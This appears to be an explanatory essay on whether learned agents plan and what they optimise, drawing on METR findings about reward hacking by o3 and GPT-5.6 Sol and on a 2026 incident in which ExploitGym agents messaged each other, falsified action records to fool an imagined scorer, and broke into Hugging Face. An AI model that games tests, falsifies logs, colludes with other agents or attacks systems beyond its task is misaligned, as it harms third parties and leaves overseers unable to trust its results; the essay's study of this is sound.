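Some learned agents contain a planner. The Sokoban network clearly does, and Leela's network probably does too. Nobody wrote a planning procedure into either of them. The Sokoban network developed its own by training on rewards, and Leela's developed look-ahead while learning to predict the results of an outside search.

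This doesn't mean that every capable agent plans internally. The researchers chose games in which thinking ahead is useful, and Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles that were likely to require it. But people will want AI agents to carry out long projects, where thinking ahead is useful too. The evidence refutes the claim that learned agents can't plan, but Turner never made that claim. The objection he went on to defend is weaker, and his sketch of a diamond-valuing agent includes a planner.

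The claim that learned agents contain no single utility function has held up better. The maze network pursues different goals in different situations. Leela's network has an evaluator but often acts against it. The Sokoban network's preference for short routes comes from the speed at which routes form, not from any score. Researchers have not found a function in any of these networks that ranks complete outcomes and controls every choice.

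However, these networks are tiny compared with current language models, and each learned only one game, so none had the varied training that Ruthenis expected to produce a single controlling goal. Language models have very varied training, but the evidence about their goals comes almost entirely from their behaviour, which fits more than one account of what is inside them.

An agent without a single utility function can still be vulnerable to errors in how it compares plans. The Sokoban network builds its routes through small local comparisons, so an error that grew a little with every step could mislead it, as it could Turner's hill-climbing planner.

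## What AI agents have been observed to do

Researchers have traced how a small neural network chooses a route for a box, but they understand far less about how a large language model decides what to do during an hours-long programming project. Most of the evidence about such agents comes from observing their behaviour.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent group that tests AI agents, describes how leading models behaved on the group's programming and AI research tasks. It concentrates on OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a certain calculation as fast as possible. Its program skipped the calculation, returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out, and kept the system from timing it properly.

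METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or about 30% of runs. o3 reward hacked in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to exploit and may have prompted o3 to try. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

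### Did the model know?

Early examples of reward hacking could be explained by ignorance. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game, for instance, had no concept of what its designers wanted. That explanation fits o3 less well. After o3 planned to return the ready-made answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". These answers show that o3 could tell the difference when asked, but not that it considered the user's intention while making the plan.

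METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. It ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to reward hack. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives some of the results. o3 planned to hack in 16 runs with the original prompt, and in 19 when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. The increase may be chance, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 runs, though it may have realised that the story was made up.

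METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. A desire for reward therefore can't explain the cheating by itself, unless o3 mistook the tests for training. A desire to pass tests could explain it, and so could habit. METR's own explanation is that o3 learned to cheat in training and kept cheating in tests that resembled training.

In one task, the agent often wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, although nobody had supplied any. This looks like a habit left over from training, but a planner with a mistaken belief about its situation might do the same.

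METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores. It knows of only one case of a person cheating the way the models do. But people can also cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and a few have.

### When a score stops measuring ability

A year later, a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) counted it as cheating when Sol exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method that the task ruled out. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

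| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top and bottom estimates differ by a factor of about 24. METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. An estimate of 270 hours therefore extends a trend far beyond the longest task, and a little cheating on the longest tasks can change that trend a great deal, so the gap between the estimates doesn't mean that Sol cheated in nearly every run.

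An invented example shows how counting cheating as success can inflate a model's time horizon. Suppose a model honestly completes 60% of 8-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. If its success rate falls by the same amount each time task length doubles, it reaches 50% at 11.3 hours, which is the model's time horizon. Now suppose that counting cheating as success raises the two rates to 65% and 62%. The rate then falls by only three percentage points per doubling, so it takes four more doublings after 16 hours to reach 50%, and the time horizon becomes 256 hours. At most 22 runs in 100 at either length have changed from failure to success, but the model appears about 23 times as capable by this measure.

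The true value V is Sol's ability to do the work, and the proxy U is passing the tests. Passing was a reasonable measure of ability while models seldom cheated. It became much less informative once training produced a model that was good at passing tests by cheating, especially on long tasks, where honest success is hardest. This is Goodhart's law in its original sense, but it doesn't show that V fell, whereas V did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Sol may be a better programmer than earlier models, and 11.3 hours may even be too low, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated.

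METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR was also somewhat reassured that the cheating was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review the evaluation before publication, but METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

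### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

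OpenAI had been using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and return a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

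ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible, because the specified weakness could not be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Per task, the agents discussed unsolved ones about 47 times as often as solved ones.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into the programs. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. So they looked for ways to make a false success look real. Some learned to falsify parts of the record, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records contain small, successful tests of this. Others thought that data held by Hugging Face might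 reveal how the scorer worked, which was one reason they broke into Hugging Face.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI did not use such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. They spent days trying to deceive a scorer that existed only in their understanding of the test. This resembles Turner's evaluation-child, whose mental model of his mother could lead him to do things she never asked for or rewarded.

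### What the agents were after

The published accounts differ on why the agents attacked. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, though many gave more than one reason.

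| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or records of other attempts. These figures are uncertain, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, classified the agents' reasons, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check its work in detail. They had noticed that it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They also say that the two main interests were hard to tell apart, since an agent might seek other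 agents' records to learn about the scorer.

The reasons also come from what the agents wrote, which may not be why they acted. Golechha and colleagues had already found such mismatches in their coding experiments. Outsiders can check little in this case, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report contains almost no excerpts.

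#### Grader-optimisation?

Turner uses "grader-optimiser" to mean an agent that aims only at a high score from its grader. Much of the agents' behaviour fits this description. They formed a detailed picture of the scorer and planned around its likely objections. They warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, in case the scorer detected that they had seen it too early. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task, and many agents wrote that it was not.

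Other behaviour suggests that a high score was not the only aim. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but give the others useful information. One of them reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero", so it may have thought it had nothing to lose. But agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some wrote that they wanted to help their peers. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, which may have made it tend to help other agents whatever the effect on its own score.

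Ethical concerns also occasionally changed what agents did. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the group for permission. A third objected that this would manipulate a person, and the email was never sent. These concerns resemble Turner's shards, but they rarely stopped an agent. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

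Turner had hoped that an agent's other values would make it reject a plan that served one of those values badly. In this case, the agents often recognised the problem but gave it too little weight to reject the plan.

#### Or persistence?

OpenAI had also trained the main model to keep working on hard problems for a long time. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed the agents, the more likely they were to use the message board. One investigator wrote a personal account of the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communication, concealment and influence over the evaluator were useful for doing so.

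In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, but had come to see that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Persistence explains how long the agents kept going and how far they went, but not what they were trying to achieve. The instructions clearly allowed them to use only the specified weakness. An agent that persisted at that task would have kept looking for a way to use it, or reported that there was none. Instead, the agents stopped pursuing the task and began trying to get a pass. In the first hours, most of their messages were about valid solutions, but by 10 July most were about ways to deceive the scorer.

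OpenAI found a likely cause in the model's training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that during the training runs that led to the incident, agents increasingly cheated in this way and increasingly probed the surrounding computer systems when the expected tools didn't work. Like the coding experiments, this is good evidence that reward caused the cheating, but not that the agents wanted reward or a high score.

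#### Why impossible tasks can't settle it

One agent might care only about passing, while another would much rather succeed honestly but would settle for a false pass. Both have a reason to cheat on an impossible task, because neither can succeed honestly. If they could solve a task honestly but cheating was easier, the first agent would cheat and the second would do the work.

Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any model, so the incident provides little evidence about this choice. METR's tests of o3 and Sol include easier tasks, but METR hasn't reported how often a model cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. The Hugging Face agents' behaviour fits an interest in the grader better than persistence at the assigned task. We can't tell from the evidence whether passing was their only aim, as Turner's term requires, or whether they had several aims and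 passing took priority when the task proved impossible.

The incident is clearer evidence about how much search an agent needs. Each agent tried a few ideas, without considering every plan, and posted whatever worked for the others to use immediately. If the whole group adopted the best of 1,200 agents' discoveries, that would add about 10 bits of optimisation pressure to each agent's own search. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others soon abandoned their own tasks to join in. Wei Dai had worried about collective searches of this kind turning up dangerous ideas.

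### How often agents do what people ask

Agents usually attract attention when something goes wrong, so publicised cases give a poor idea of how they normally behave. METR detected no reward hacking in 99.3% of o3's runs on HCAST. If "tens of thousands" of ExploitGym agents means at least 20,000, at most 6% used the message board and at most 3.5% attacked Hugging Face.

Some of the other agents may also have cheated, since Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board or taken part in the attack. With an OpenAI researcher, they also looked at other material that agents had left in the same storage area, though not as messages, and most of it seemed to concern cheating on similar tasks. The true rates of cheating in METR's 2025 tests may also be higher than the reported ones. When METR compared its two detection methods on an older model, they found five cases of cheating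 between them, but only two of the five turned up with both methods.

The July test was also unusual because OpenAI had removed some safeguards to see what the models could do at their most capable, and had given some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy. After the incident, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model compromised computer systems during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers use. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and nobody outside the company has reported repeating them.

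If the result holds, failures are much rarer in ordinary use than in the test, but they can still add up over many runs. A failure that occurs in 1% of test runs and 0.01% of ordinary runs would happen about 100 times in a million ordinary runs.
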